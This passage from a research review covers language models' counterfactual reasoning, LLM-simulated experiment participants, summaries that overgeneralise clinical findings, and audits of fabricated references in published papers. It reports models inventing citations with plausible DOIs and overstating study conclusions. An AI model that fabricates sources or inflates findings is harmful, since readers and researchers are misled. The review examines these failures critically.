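Neural networks can learn all three steps if the task provides enough information. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences of numbers instead of text. Each sequence contains pairs $(x, y)$ that follow the rule

$$y=\beta x+u$$

where the slope $\beta$ stays the same within a sequence and the noise $u$ differs from pair to pair. The prompt then points to one of the pairs, $(x_j, y_j)$, and asks what $y$ would have been if $x$ had been $x'$. Since $u_j=y_j-\beta x_j$, the answer is

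$$y'=y_j+\beta(x'-x_j)$$

For example, if the slope is 2 and the pair is (3, 7), the noise is 1. If $x$ had been 5, $y$ would have been 11. Without the noise, the prediction would be 10. The network is given neither the slope nor the noise, so it has to estimate the slope from all the pairs and then carry over the noise from the pair in question.

With enough pairs in the prompt, a 12-layer transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, had nearly the lowest error possible. Attention layers let a transformer copy information from earlier in the prompt. Older designs without these layers could also do the task but needed more pairs, while a transformer without them did no better than guessing the average. The transformers also learned some curved relationships and rules where the noise multiplies the result. There were preliminary successes with simulated populations of predators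 and prey.

The experiment had conditions that research questions usually lack. During training, the network saw the correct counterfactual answer to every question, which the researchers could calculate because they had generated the noise. Nobody can provide such answers for real patients. All the sequences also had the same causal structure, with no hidden variable that affected both $x$ and $y$, the way the severity of an illness can affect both treatment and recovery.

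The noise was also recoverable, because once the slope is known, each pair is compatible with exactly one value of $u$. Miller and colleagues prove that their approach extends to any rule with this property. Survival lacks this property, so trial data alone can't show whether a treated survivor would have lived without the drug.

More computing power would not remove these obstacles. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes recoverable noise and known mechanisms as assumptions, "not automatic consequences of scale". When researchers cannot verify these assumptions, it recommends reporting uncertainty or a range instead of one confident prediction.

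Ablations are easier in one respect, because researchers could in principle train a model on the results of thousands of completed ones. The model's forecasts might then help them decide which new ablations to run.

### When the premise contradicts what the model has learned

A hypothetical question often requires the model to set aside something it learned in training. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to ignore the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

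They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing gives 50%. Each prompt began with a premise:

| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with what the model knows | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Excessive rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Near 50% |

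The models also did well when the premise was irrelevant to the question. With a contradictory premise, their answers sometimes followed the premise and sometimes what they had learned. Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy to about 90% where the premise added something new, but barely helped with contradictions.

Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial world of made-up entities, without the post-training that rewards models for sticking to the facts. They did this to rule out such post-training as the cause of the problem. Further training on counterfactual questions still often failed to teach the skill, and it often damaged facts the networks had already stored.

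Some of the questions have debatable answers, though. If excessive rain made deserts expand, it might still rot cactus roots, and the question doesn't specify which other facts remain true. The categories also use different questions, so the contradictory ones may have been harder for other reasons. *MemoReason* (2026) raises a similar objection to earlier benchmarks, some of which compared made-up material with unrelated factual questions. The fall to 50% is too large to dismiss, but part of it may have causes other than stored knowledge.

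In research, a contradictory premise can be a surprising result. Suppose a log shows that a classifier became more accurate when the researchers removed a component, and someone asks what would have happened if they had also removed it from a larger version. Published ablations mostly report a drop in performance. A model that falls back on that pattern will predict a drop here too, even though the only relevant evidence in its prompt points to a gain.

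Newer models still have difficulty with hypothetical premises. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on open-ended questions and listed "premise drift" among their failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, which the study attributes to the more stable mechanisms governing them. Questions about ablations are scientific but lack that advantage, because no known law predicts a classifier's accuracy after someone removes one of its components.

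## Predicted results and simulated participants

A forecast can be useful even when nobody can derive the result in advance. If a research team has ten ideas for a message about climate policy but only enough money to test two, it needs a reasonable guess about which two will work. Several groups have checked how well language models make such guesses, mostly by comparing the models' predictions with the results of past experiments on people.

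### Forecasts of survey experiments

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper from 2024, tried this with GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. Each prompt contained a profile of a fictional person (age, education, ethnicity, sex, party and outlook), the material that one group in the experiment had seen, and the answer scale. GPT-4 then answered as that person. The researchers did this for both the treatment and the control group and took the difference as the predicted effect:

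$$\widehat{\text{effect}}=\text{mean simulated answer with treatment}-\text{mean simulated answer without it}$$

If simulated participants rate their support for a tax at an average of 58 out of 100 after reading a message, and at 50 without reading it, the message's predicted effect is 8 points. Unlike a real person, a simulated participant can answer in both groups, but neither answer is an observation of anyone.

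*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants in the version that *Nature* published in July. GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, and its predictions were at least as good as those of human forecasters. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. This matters because a model might otherwise repeat a result from its training data, a danger that *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* pointed out in 2023.

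The predictions were less accurate for 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions at once, but still about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of experts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) adds that the 2024 predictions correlated weakly with the results of field experiments and with differences in effect between groups such as men and women.

The other well-known result from 2024 comes from BrainBench, a neuroscience test developed by a team led by University College London. Each question presents a real abstract and a version with altered results, and the task is to pick the real one. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*, language models were right 81% of the time and human experts 63%, while a model specialised in neuroscience reached 86%. Guessing would give 50%. Choosing between two given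 results is easier than writing the right one unaided, so a model that does well on BrainBench may still invent a number for an ablation.

Later studies extended the method to other kinds of experiment. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers with 78% accuracy. Some of this accuracy could come from recall, since such papers are likely to be in the training data. Accuracy was lower for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one condition changes the effect of another.

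### Right direction, wrong size

A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted numbers are right. If every prediction were twice the measured effect, the correlation would still be 1. GPT-4's predictions for the survey experiments were about twice the measured effects, as the taz newspaper report *Der berechenbare Mensch* explains, and human forecasters also overestimated them. In the 156 repeated experiments, the models' effects were two to three times too large.

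The error matters when planning a study because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A team that relied on a forecast twice the true effect would recruit a quarter of the people it needed. The team could divide every forecast by two, but it would need real experiments to know that two was the right number.

Part of the exaggeration may come from simulated answers varying too little. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) cites earlier work in which simulated groups had realistic averages but individuals differed too little. The 156 experiments measured effects relative to the spread of the answers. If a message raises support by 5 points and the standard deviation is 20, the standardised effect is 0.25. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 10, the same 5 points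 become 0.5.

Asking a model for the result directly can be even worse than simulating participants. *Automated Social Science* (2024) described experiments on simulated people to a model and asked it to predict the results. Its estimates were on average 13.2 times larger than the effects the simulations produced.

### A price that also changes the shop

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that simulated customers responded to price partly in the wrong direction. They asked GPT-4o mini whether a customer in a grocery store would buy each of 40 products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price, and collected 50 answers for each combination. They also surveyed 991 Americans, who bought less as the price rose, whereas the simulated customers bought more at first and then less, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

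Changing a price in a survey does not change what a real shopper paid last month, but it can change the past price a model generates for a simulated shopper. When Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in the last price the customer had paid, it gave higher past prices when the current price was higher. Competitors' prices and the number of days until the product expired rose too. These things often go together in real shops, so the model's answers are plausible as descriptions of shops but unsuitable for an experiment meant to change only the price. For example, a very low price might imply that the product is about to expire, which would explain why simulated customers avoided it.

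Write $s$ for the unstated setting and $p$ for the price. The simulated chance of a purchase is then

$$P(\text{buy}\mid p)=\sum_s P(\text{buy}\mid p,s)\,P(s\mid p)$$

In a proper experiment, the last term does not depend on $p$. Suppose there are only two settings, an ordinary shop and an expensive one where everything costs more, with these chances of a purchase (invented for illustration):

| Price | Ordinary shop | Expensive shop |
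|---|---|---|
| $5 | 60% | 80% |
| $7 | 20% | 60% |

At $5, the model's answers fit the ordinary shop 80% of the time and a more expensive shop 20% of the time, which gives a purchase rate of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%. At $7, they fit the ordinary shop only 20% of the time, which gives 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 52%. In the simulation, the higher price therefore lowers the purchase rate by 12 points. If the mix of shops had stayed at 80 to 20, the rate at $7 would have been 28%, a drop of 36 points. The simulated drop is 24 points smaller because raising the price also moved customers to the more expensive shop. This is the same problem as comparing patients who took a drug with untreated people who were healthier to begin with.

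Adding details to the prompt can hold the setting fixed, but it can also make simulated customers behave less realistically. Specifying the customers' demographics made the demand curve more realistic but did not fully correct it. When Gui and Toubia also specified the competing price in the Coca-Cola example, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competing product and never when it cost more. Real shoppers vary more, and many don't check the competing price. In another test, which added up to 30 personal traits to the prompt, the first traits improved the predictions and later ones made them worse.

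Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment, including that the price is drawn at random and from what range. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers, so some of the improvement may come from the change of role.

They also argue that no future model can solve the problem while the prompt stays ambiguous. "What do customers do when the price happens to be $7?" and "What do they do when a researcher sets it to $7?" have different answers, so a model can't answer both correctly from a single prompt that could mean either. That is true, but a model that always took the prompt to mean the second question would work well for experimenters.

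Training GPT-4o mini on people's answers improved its predictions more than rewording the prompt did. With the original prompt, the average gap between simulated and human purchase rates was 0.532, worse than predicting 50% every time, which can never be off by more than 0.5. A new prompt that described the experiment reduced the gap to 0.397. Gui and Toubia then trained the model on people's answers about three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. The gap fell to 0.134 with the original prompt and to 0.113 when both training and testing used the new prompt.

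### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

Most researchers who simulate an experiment have no measured effect to compare with, so they check whether the simulated answers look like real ones. Li and Ji tested whether this check works. They used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku to simulate an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none.

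The error in a predicted effect is the error in the treatment group minus the error in the control group. Suppose the true averages are 55 with a message and 50 without. A model that predicts 75 and 70 is 20 points off each time but gets the effect right. A model that predicts 52 and 53 is only 3 points off each time, but it predicts a loss of 1 point instead of a gain of 5.

In the experiment, the models' answers differed from those of the people they simulated by 24 to 26 points on average. Two simple regressions were off by 23 to 24 points, so the models looked almost as good. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions, which had the advantage of learning from the human answers. Across countries, the realism of the answers and the accuracy of the estimated effects had a correlation of only 0.10.

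Choosing a prompt for its realism could increase the error in the estimated effect. The most realistic prompt, which gave the model examples from similar people, increased this error for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude, the error in the effect on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that made the model reason through a psychological theory reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but a researcher checking only for realism would not consistently have chosen it.

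The models were least accurate about action. Belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with action among the human participants (0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 among the simulated ones, and 0.75 with the theory prompt. People often hold an opinion without acting on it, and the simulations seem to have missed much of this gap between belief and action. Gui and Toubia cite a similar result from 11 behavioural economics experiments, where simulations predicted individuals' answers well but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects.

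All three models in Li and Ji's experiment are small, so larger ones may do better, but a study of 27 models, including GPT-5.2, suggests that predicting individuals is still hard. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* reports that the models had to predict how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to social media posts. They were right 70.7% of the time on average, less than the 79.3% they would have scored by always choosing the most common reactions. In a second test, with only likes and dislikes, the best models did better than chance after the researchers corrected for how common likes were. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that in another study, digital twins, which are simulations of particular people, failed to replicate those people's views.

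### Adding simulated participants to real ones

*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) judges simulated participants too unreliable to replace people and proposes using the model's predictions as extra measurements inside a randomised experiment. One way to do this is prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023 that *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) cites. For each group in the experiment, it estimates the average answer as

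$$\hat m=\bar Y_{\text{people}}+\lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{simulated}}-\bar f_{\text{people}}\right)$$

Here $\bar Y_{\text{people}}$ is the average answer of the real participants, $\bar f_{\text{people}}$ is the model's average prediction for those same participants, and $\bar f_{\text{simulated}}$ is its average prediction for a much larger sample from the same population. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the predictions count.

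Suppose 100 people give an average answer of 50. The model's average prediction is 62 for them and 63 for 10,000 others. With $\lambda=1$, we subtract the model's 12-point overestimate for the 100 people from its prediction of 63 for the others, which gives an estimate of 51. If the 100 people are a random sample, the estimate is right on average however bad the model is.

The gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the predictions and the real answers within the group. With the best $\lambda$ and a very large simulated sample, the variance falls to $1-\rho^2$ times its original value. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 real participants give about as much precision as 133 would without the predictions, and at 0.3 they give about as much as 110. This gain is modest, and the method still requires real participants in both the treatment and the control group, so it can't supply the result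 of an experiment that nobody ran.

### Hallucinations as hypotheses

Some researchers think that unsupported output can be useful in science. Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2024), in *Genesis*, describe a robot laboratory for yeast biology that they plan to expand until it can run a thousand cycles of experiments a day. They consider invented references unacceptable, but suggest that a hallucination may be a good hypothesis if it is probable, new and testable in the laboratory. Testing a wrong guess would use only a small part of such a laboratory's capacity.

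Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Hallucinations Help?*, tested a stronger claim, that false descriptions can improve predictions about possible drugs. They gave seven models a molecule's structure as a string of characters and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the molecule inhibits HIV. In some prompts they added a language model's description of the molecule. A checking tool rated these descriptions only 7% to 21% consistent with reference texts. Adding them improved the average score in 12 of 21 combinations of predicting model and describing model.

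The scores are AUROCs in percent, so guessing gives 50. The last column uses the fact that reversing all of a model's answers turns a score of $x$ into $100-x$:

| Predicting model | String only | With best hallucinated description | With true facts | String only, answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 44.1 | 53.7 | 45.5 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 57.5 | 64.1 | 58.3 |
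| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 55.3 | 56.1 | 50.1 |

Falcon3-Mamba is the main success in Yuan and colleagues' paper, because hallucinated descriptions helped it more than facts from a chemical database did. But it originally scored below chance, and reversing its answers would have helped more than any description. Llama-3.1 had the largest gain, but reversing its original answers would have helped slightly more than the best hallucinated description, though less than facts did. GPT-4o's improvement is harder to dismiss. For six of the seven models, however, facts gave a better average than any of the three main sources of hallucinated descriptions.

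Yuan and colleagues suggest that the descriptions act as "implicit counterfactuals" that help a model generalise. Their experiment can't establish this, because a mostly false description may also contain something true, and none of the prompts used a description of a different molecule, which would have shown whether the content mattered. Even if it did, a chemist could use the prediction after testing it, but could not put a false description of the molecule's structure in a paper.

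In *Valuable Hallucinations*, Chen and Wang (2025) define a valuable hallucination as a statement that is not true now but could become true. They report that a prompt asking for reasoning and evidence raised the share of hallucinations that were valuable from 6.45% to 7.92%. The number of valuable ones stayed at eight, while the total fell from 124 to 101. One of their examples is an explanation of "CCCC formulas", which do not exist in chemistry. They think these formulas could inspire research, but a student who asked what they were would have learned something false.

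Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) found in *Confabulation* that hallucinated replies in three sets of conversations read more like stories than truthful ones, and that more story-like replies were slightly more coherent. They see this as a useful ability and defend confabulation. In a research paper, the same coherence makes an invented result harder to notice.

A hypothesis becomes misleading when someone reports it as a result. "The message raised support by 8 points (n = 10,000)" is a hallucinated counterfactual if the 10,000 participants were simulated. Adding simulated participants only gives a more precise estimate of what the model would answer, so the large sample makes the claim look more reliable than it is. The sociologist Josef Brüderl, quoted in taz, fears that such results will go into the next generation of synthetic data, which will then produce further results.

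## Invented references and overstated findings, in tests and in published papers

A language model's summary of an experiment on real people can claim more than the experiment found. In one trial, the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. Researchers have been able to count invented references in millions of published papers because a search can reveal that a cited paper doesn't exist. Looking up the dulaglutide trial would confirm that it exists but would not expose the overstatement in the summary.

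### Summaries that go beyond the study

The dulaglutide summary comes from an experiment by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half of them from medical journals, and 100 full clinical articles. The researchers marked a text as generalised if its conclusions had at least one of three features:

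| Feature | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| A claim about a whole category, with no quantity | Patients given aspirin after joint surgery had more blood clots within 90 days than those given enoxaparin | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin |
| A result in the present tense | Coffee did not cause significantly more extra heartbeats | Coffee does not significantly increase them |
| A recommendation | The results support the Mediterranean diet for preventing further heart disease | Doctors should consider it as a preferred diet for heart patients |

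A summary overgeneralises under this definition if it has such a conclusion and the original doesn't. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader claim, so the coffee summary counts as an error because of its tense alone, even if every later trial supports it.

Only 20% of the medical abstracts had generalised conclusions. Most of the models' summaries of those abstracts had more:

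| Model | Simple request | Request that forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made generalised conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude. Overall, it raised the odds of such a conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation, and they tried only one such instruction. A request to keep the past tense, the dose and the length of the trial might work better, since it specifies the details that the summaries lost.

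The paper overstates some of these differences. It reports that Llama 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely to generalise than the abstracts, but 39 is an odds ratio. Odds are the number of texts with a feature divided by the number without it. If the share of texts with a feature rises from 20% to 89%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 8.1, a factor of 32, while the share rises by a factor of 4.5. The paper also counts six of the ten models as significantly worse than the abstracts, although one of them, ChatGPT-4.5, has a p-value of 0.047, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.025 given in the paper's methods.

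The choice of journals also affected the results. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 were already generalised, so few were left for a summary to broaden, and GPT-4 Turbo's summaries raised the number only to 91. Nearly all of its measured overgeneralisation therefore came from the medical abstracts, and leading medical journals commonly report results in the past tense.

Peters and Chin-Yee could compare the models with people on the 100 clinical articles, because experts had summarised the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not generalise significantly more often than the articles. The odds of generalising were 4.85 times as high for summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the experts' summaries. The abstract's phrase "nearly five times more likely" again overstates the difference. If a third of the experts' summaries had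 generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 71% of the models' summaries did, or about twice as many. The experts were also writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have done worse.

The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. A low temperature mostly failed to help in the experiments on missing facts, but summarising is a different task because the prompt includes the dose and the length of the trial. All ten models date from before April 2025, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

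### Reference lists on request

Researchers usually test references by asking a model for a short literature review and looking up everything it cites. In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six reviews, two on each of three mental disorders (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). They counted a reference as real if they could find a publication that closely matched its title and authors, even if other details were wrong. They counted a reference as invented only after searching several databases and the journal issue without finding a match.

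| Disorder | References | Invented | Real, with errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 68 | 4 (6%) | 23 (34%) | 41 (60%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 (28%) | 17 (28%) | 26 (43%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 (29%) | 24 (50%) | 10 (21%) |
| All | 176 | 35 (20%) | 64 (36%) | 77 (44%) |

The paper concludes that nearly two thirds of the references were fabricated or inaccurate, but its own counts give 99 out of 176, or 56%, and only 20% were invented. Combining the two kinds of error can make the problem look worse than it is, because a reader can still find a paper whose volume number is wrong and check its findings, while an invented reference has no evidence behind it.

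A working link doesn't prove that a reference is real. GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the 35 invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects. A reader who clicked the link without comparing titles could have mistaken the invented reference for a real one.

GPT-4o invented far fewer references about depression than about the other two disorders, and depression has by far the largest literature. This fits Kalai and Vempala's point that a model can learn a title that appears many times in its training data, but doesn't establish the cause. GPT-4o wrote only two reviews for each disorder, and the references within a review are not independent, because the model wrote each one with the earlier ones already in the text. The paper's significance tests treat them as independent, which makes the difference between disorders look more certain than it is.

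Older models invented references at similar or higher rates. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) checked 636 references on 42 topics and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. The GPT-4 and GPT-4o tests used different topics and prompts, so their similar figures are not evidence that progress stopped. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found rates from 19.9% to 91.4% in tests published between 2023 and 2025.

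These percentages describe what a model writes before anyone has checked it. They don't apply to published papers, because an author may delete the invented references or never ask a model for references.

### Ninety-seven million biomedical references

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published an audit of biomedical papers as a letter in *The Lancet*. It covers 2.47 million papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full-text articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) and Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describe the procedure:

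1. The researchers kept only references with a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed index gives to each paper it lists. This left 97.1 million of 125.6 million references.
2. Their software looked up each identifier and compared the title and other details on record with those in the citing paper.
3. Where the two did not match, a series of filters removed false alarms.
4. The software then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other catalogues, Crossref and OpenAlex. A reference that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated. If the paper existed but had a different identifier, the reference counted as an error.

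The researchers used AI to distinguish invented references from real ones with formatting differences, such as abbreviated titles, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

The audit flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers. Its precision was 91%, so about 3,700 of the flagged references were probably fabricated. The researchers did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the audit caught, so the number it missed is unknown.

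In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share grew to one in 458 for 2025, and among papers from 2026, up to 18 February, it was one in 277, roughly ten times the 2023 level. A second rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. It evidently counts fabricated references rather than papers, because one paper in 277 is only 36 per 10,000.

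Most of the affected papers (2,564, or 91%) had one or two fabricated references, and 246 had three or more. In one paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references that the researchers could check were fabricated, though they fitted the narrow topic and named real urologists. Review articles were 57% more likely than other papers to be affected, but they usually cite more papers, so their rate would be higher even if each reference were equally reliable. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

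### An estimate from four repositories

Zhao and colleagues arrived at a much larger number, 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 alone. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review). For PubMed Central, they used a random 10% sample of papers published since 2020.

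They searched for the title of each reference in an index built from two large catalogues, and 95.1% had a match. Many of the unmatched entries were news reports, web pages or titles that the software had read incorrectly. GPT-4o mini removed the entries that were probably not academic works, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. A second search with cleaned-up titles lowered it to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles and accepted any that had a clear record or were cited by several papers.

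Some references to real papers still had no match after all this, and always had. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers took that level as the normal error of their method and counted only the excess. If $N_t$ is the number of references in month $t$, $u_t$ the unmatched share and $b$ the earlier share, the estimate is in essence

$$\text{hallucinated references}_t=N_t\,(u_t-b)$$

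For example, if 1.0% of references used to be unmatched and 1.3% are unmatched in a later month with a million references, the estimate is 3,000 hallucinated references. The method can't identify which of the 13,000 unmatched references those are.

| Repository | Excess share, August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
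| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The arXiv data end in August 2025, and the annual total assumes that the trends continued until December. The total is itself a counterfactual estimate, since it compares the references in real papers with what those papers would have contained if the earlier error rate had continued.

The excess unmatched references were spread over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. In 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references that were later published in journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after peer review.

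### Two very different figures for PubMed Central

Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice what Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years, so the number of repositories can't explain the gap. The correction for earlier errors can't explain it either, because it reduces the larger figure.

The papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% comes to roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. This allows a rough comparison:

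| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| References covered | Those with a PubMed identifier | Academic references with a readable title |
| Test | Details don't match the identifier, and no database has the paper | No match for the title |
| Earlier error rate | Not subtracted | Subtracted |
| Type of figure | Count of flagged references | Statistical estimate |
| Per 10,000 papers in PubMed Central | 51 (last quarter of 2025) | About 1,400 (August 2025) |

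One rate is about 27 times the other. They are from slightly different months, but both were rising, so figures for the same month would probably be further apart.

The most important difference is probably that the Topaz audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so an invented reference could enter the audit only with a false number or one that belongs to another paper. The audit left out 23% of references, about 115,000 per 10,000 papers, and one would expect most of the invented ones to be in that group. If 1.2% of the group were invented, this alone would account for the whole gap, but neither audit measured that percentage.

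The larger figure could also be too high. It assumes that, without language models, the unmatched share would have stayed at its 2022 level. An excess of 0.27% and 8,140 references imply about 3 million references a month in PubMed Central. If authors began to cite more sources that are too new or too obscure for the catalogues, and this raised the unmatched share by 0.1 percentage points, the estimate would include about 3,000 real references a month, more than a third of the total. Zhao and colleagues report that their results held up under other assumptions. They consider their figure a lower bound, partly because a fake title passes their test if several papers already cite it, and they found a growing number of such titles in Google Scholar.

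A smaller audit gives some idea of how well such a subtraction works, because its researchers also checked the unmatched references by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. They compared titles by the number of single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one title $s_1$ into another, $s_2$:

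$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{d}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

Here $|s|$ is the length of a title. A reference was suspect if no title in the databases scored at least 0.9, which allows five edits for a 50-character title. This test flagged 2,950 papers, but a search by hand confirmed a hallucinated reference in only 295 of them. Most of the rest were false alarms from misread text or imperfect matching. Only 5% of papers with one suspect reference were confirmed, compared with 77% of papers with four or more.

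From 2024 to 2025, the share of flagged papers rose by 3.8 percentage points, from 14.3% to 18.1%, and the confirmed share rose by 2.3 points, from 0.28% to 2.59%. Subtracting the earlier flagged rate from the later one would therefore have overestimated the rise in confirmed cases by about 60%. The overestimate would be smaller if the researchers missed some real cases, which is likely because they gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Zhao and colleagues' search had more steps, so the size of this error can't be applied to their estimate.

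The evidence therefore supports a count of at least a few thousand fabricated references in the biomedical papers. The total for all four repositories is probably much larger, but it is too uncertain to state as precisely as 146,932.

### What the timing shows about the cause

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but both audits found the steepest rise from about mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues note that papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so they expected papers written with language models to reach PubMed Central from mid-2024. That delay can't explain the similar pattern in preprints, which appear within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the rise came with later tools that search for literature and write citations automatically.

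The timing fits language models as the main cause, but CIDRAP reports that Topaz and colleagues also name two other changes in the same years: changes in which journals the index covers, and more activity by paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. In one surgical journal, 11 papers from 2025 with the same two core authors contained a total of 15 fabricated references. Paper mills and language models can both be causes, because a mill can use a model to write its papers.

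Zhao and colleagues also estimated, from the wording of abstracts, how much authors in each field of arXiv used language models. Fields with more use had more hallucinated references. The correlation was 0.44, so differences in use account for about a fifth of the variation between fields. The pattern also held for individual papers. An author who lets a model polish the abstract is more likely to have asked a model for references, though they may still have copied the references from somewhere else.

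Authors whose papers had hallucinated references also tended to have published less before 2023 than those who wrote similar papers, by 62% on arXiv and 27% in PubMed Central. Inexperienced authors may rely more on language models, or they may know the literature less well and fail to notice a fake reference, or both.

Language models are the most likely cause of most of the increase, given the tests of reference lists, the dates and the link with AI-assisted wording. But this evidence doesn't show where a particular reference came from. Invented references were already in papers from 2023, and an author can copy one from another paper or a reference manager without using a model. Sakai and colleagues therefore argue that a hallucinated reference alone should not lead to an immediate penalty.

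### Invented references in accepted NeurIPS papers

Peer review can miss invented references even when the reviewers are experts on AI. The company GPTZero ran its automated reference checker on 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Its staff checked the results and reported 100 hallucinated references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Three to five reviewers had read each paper.

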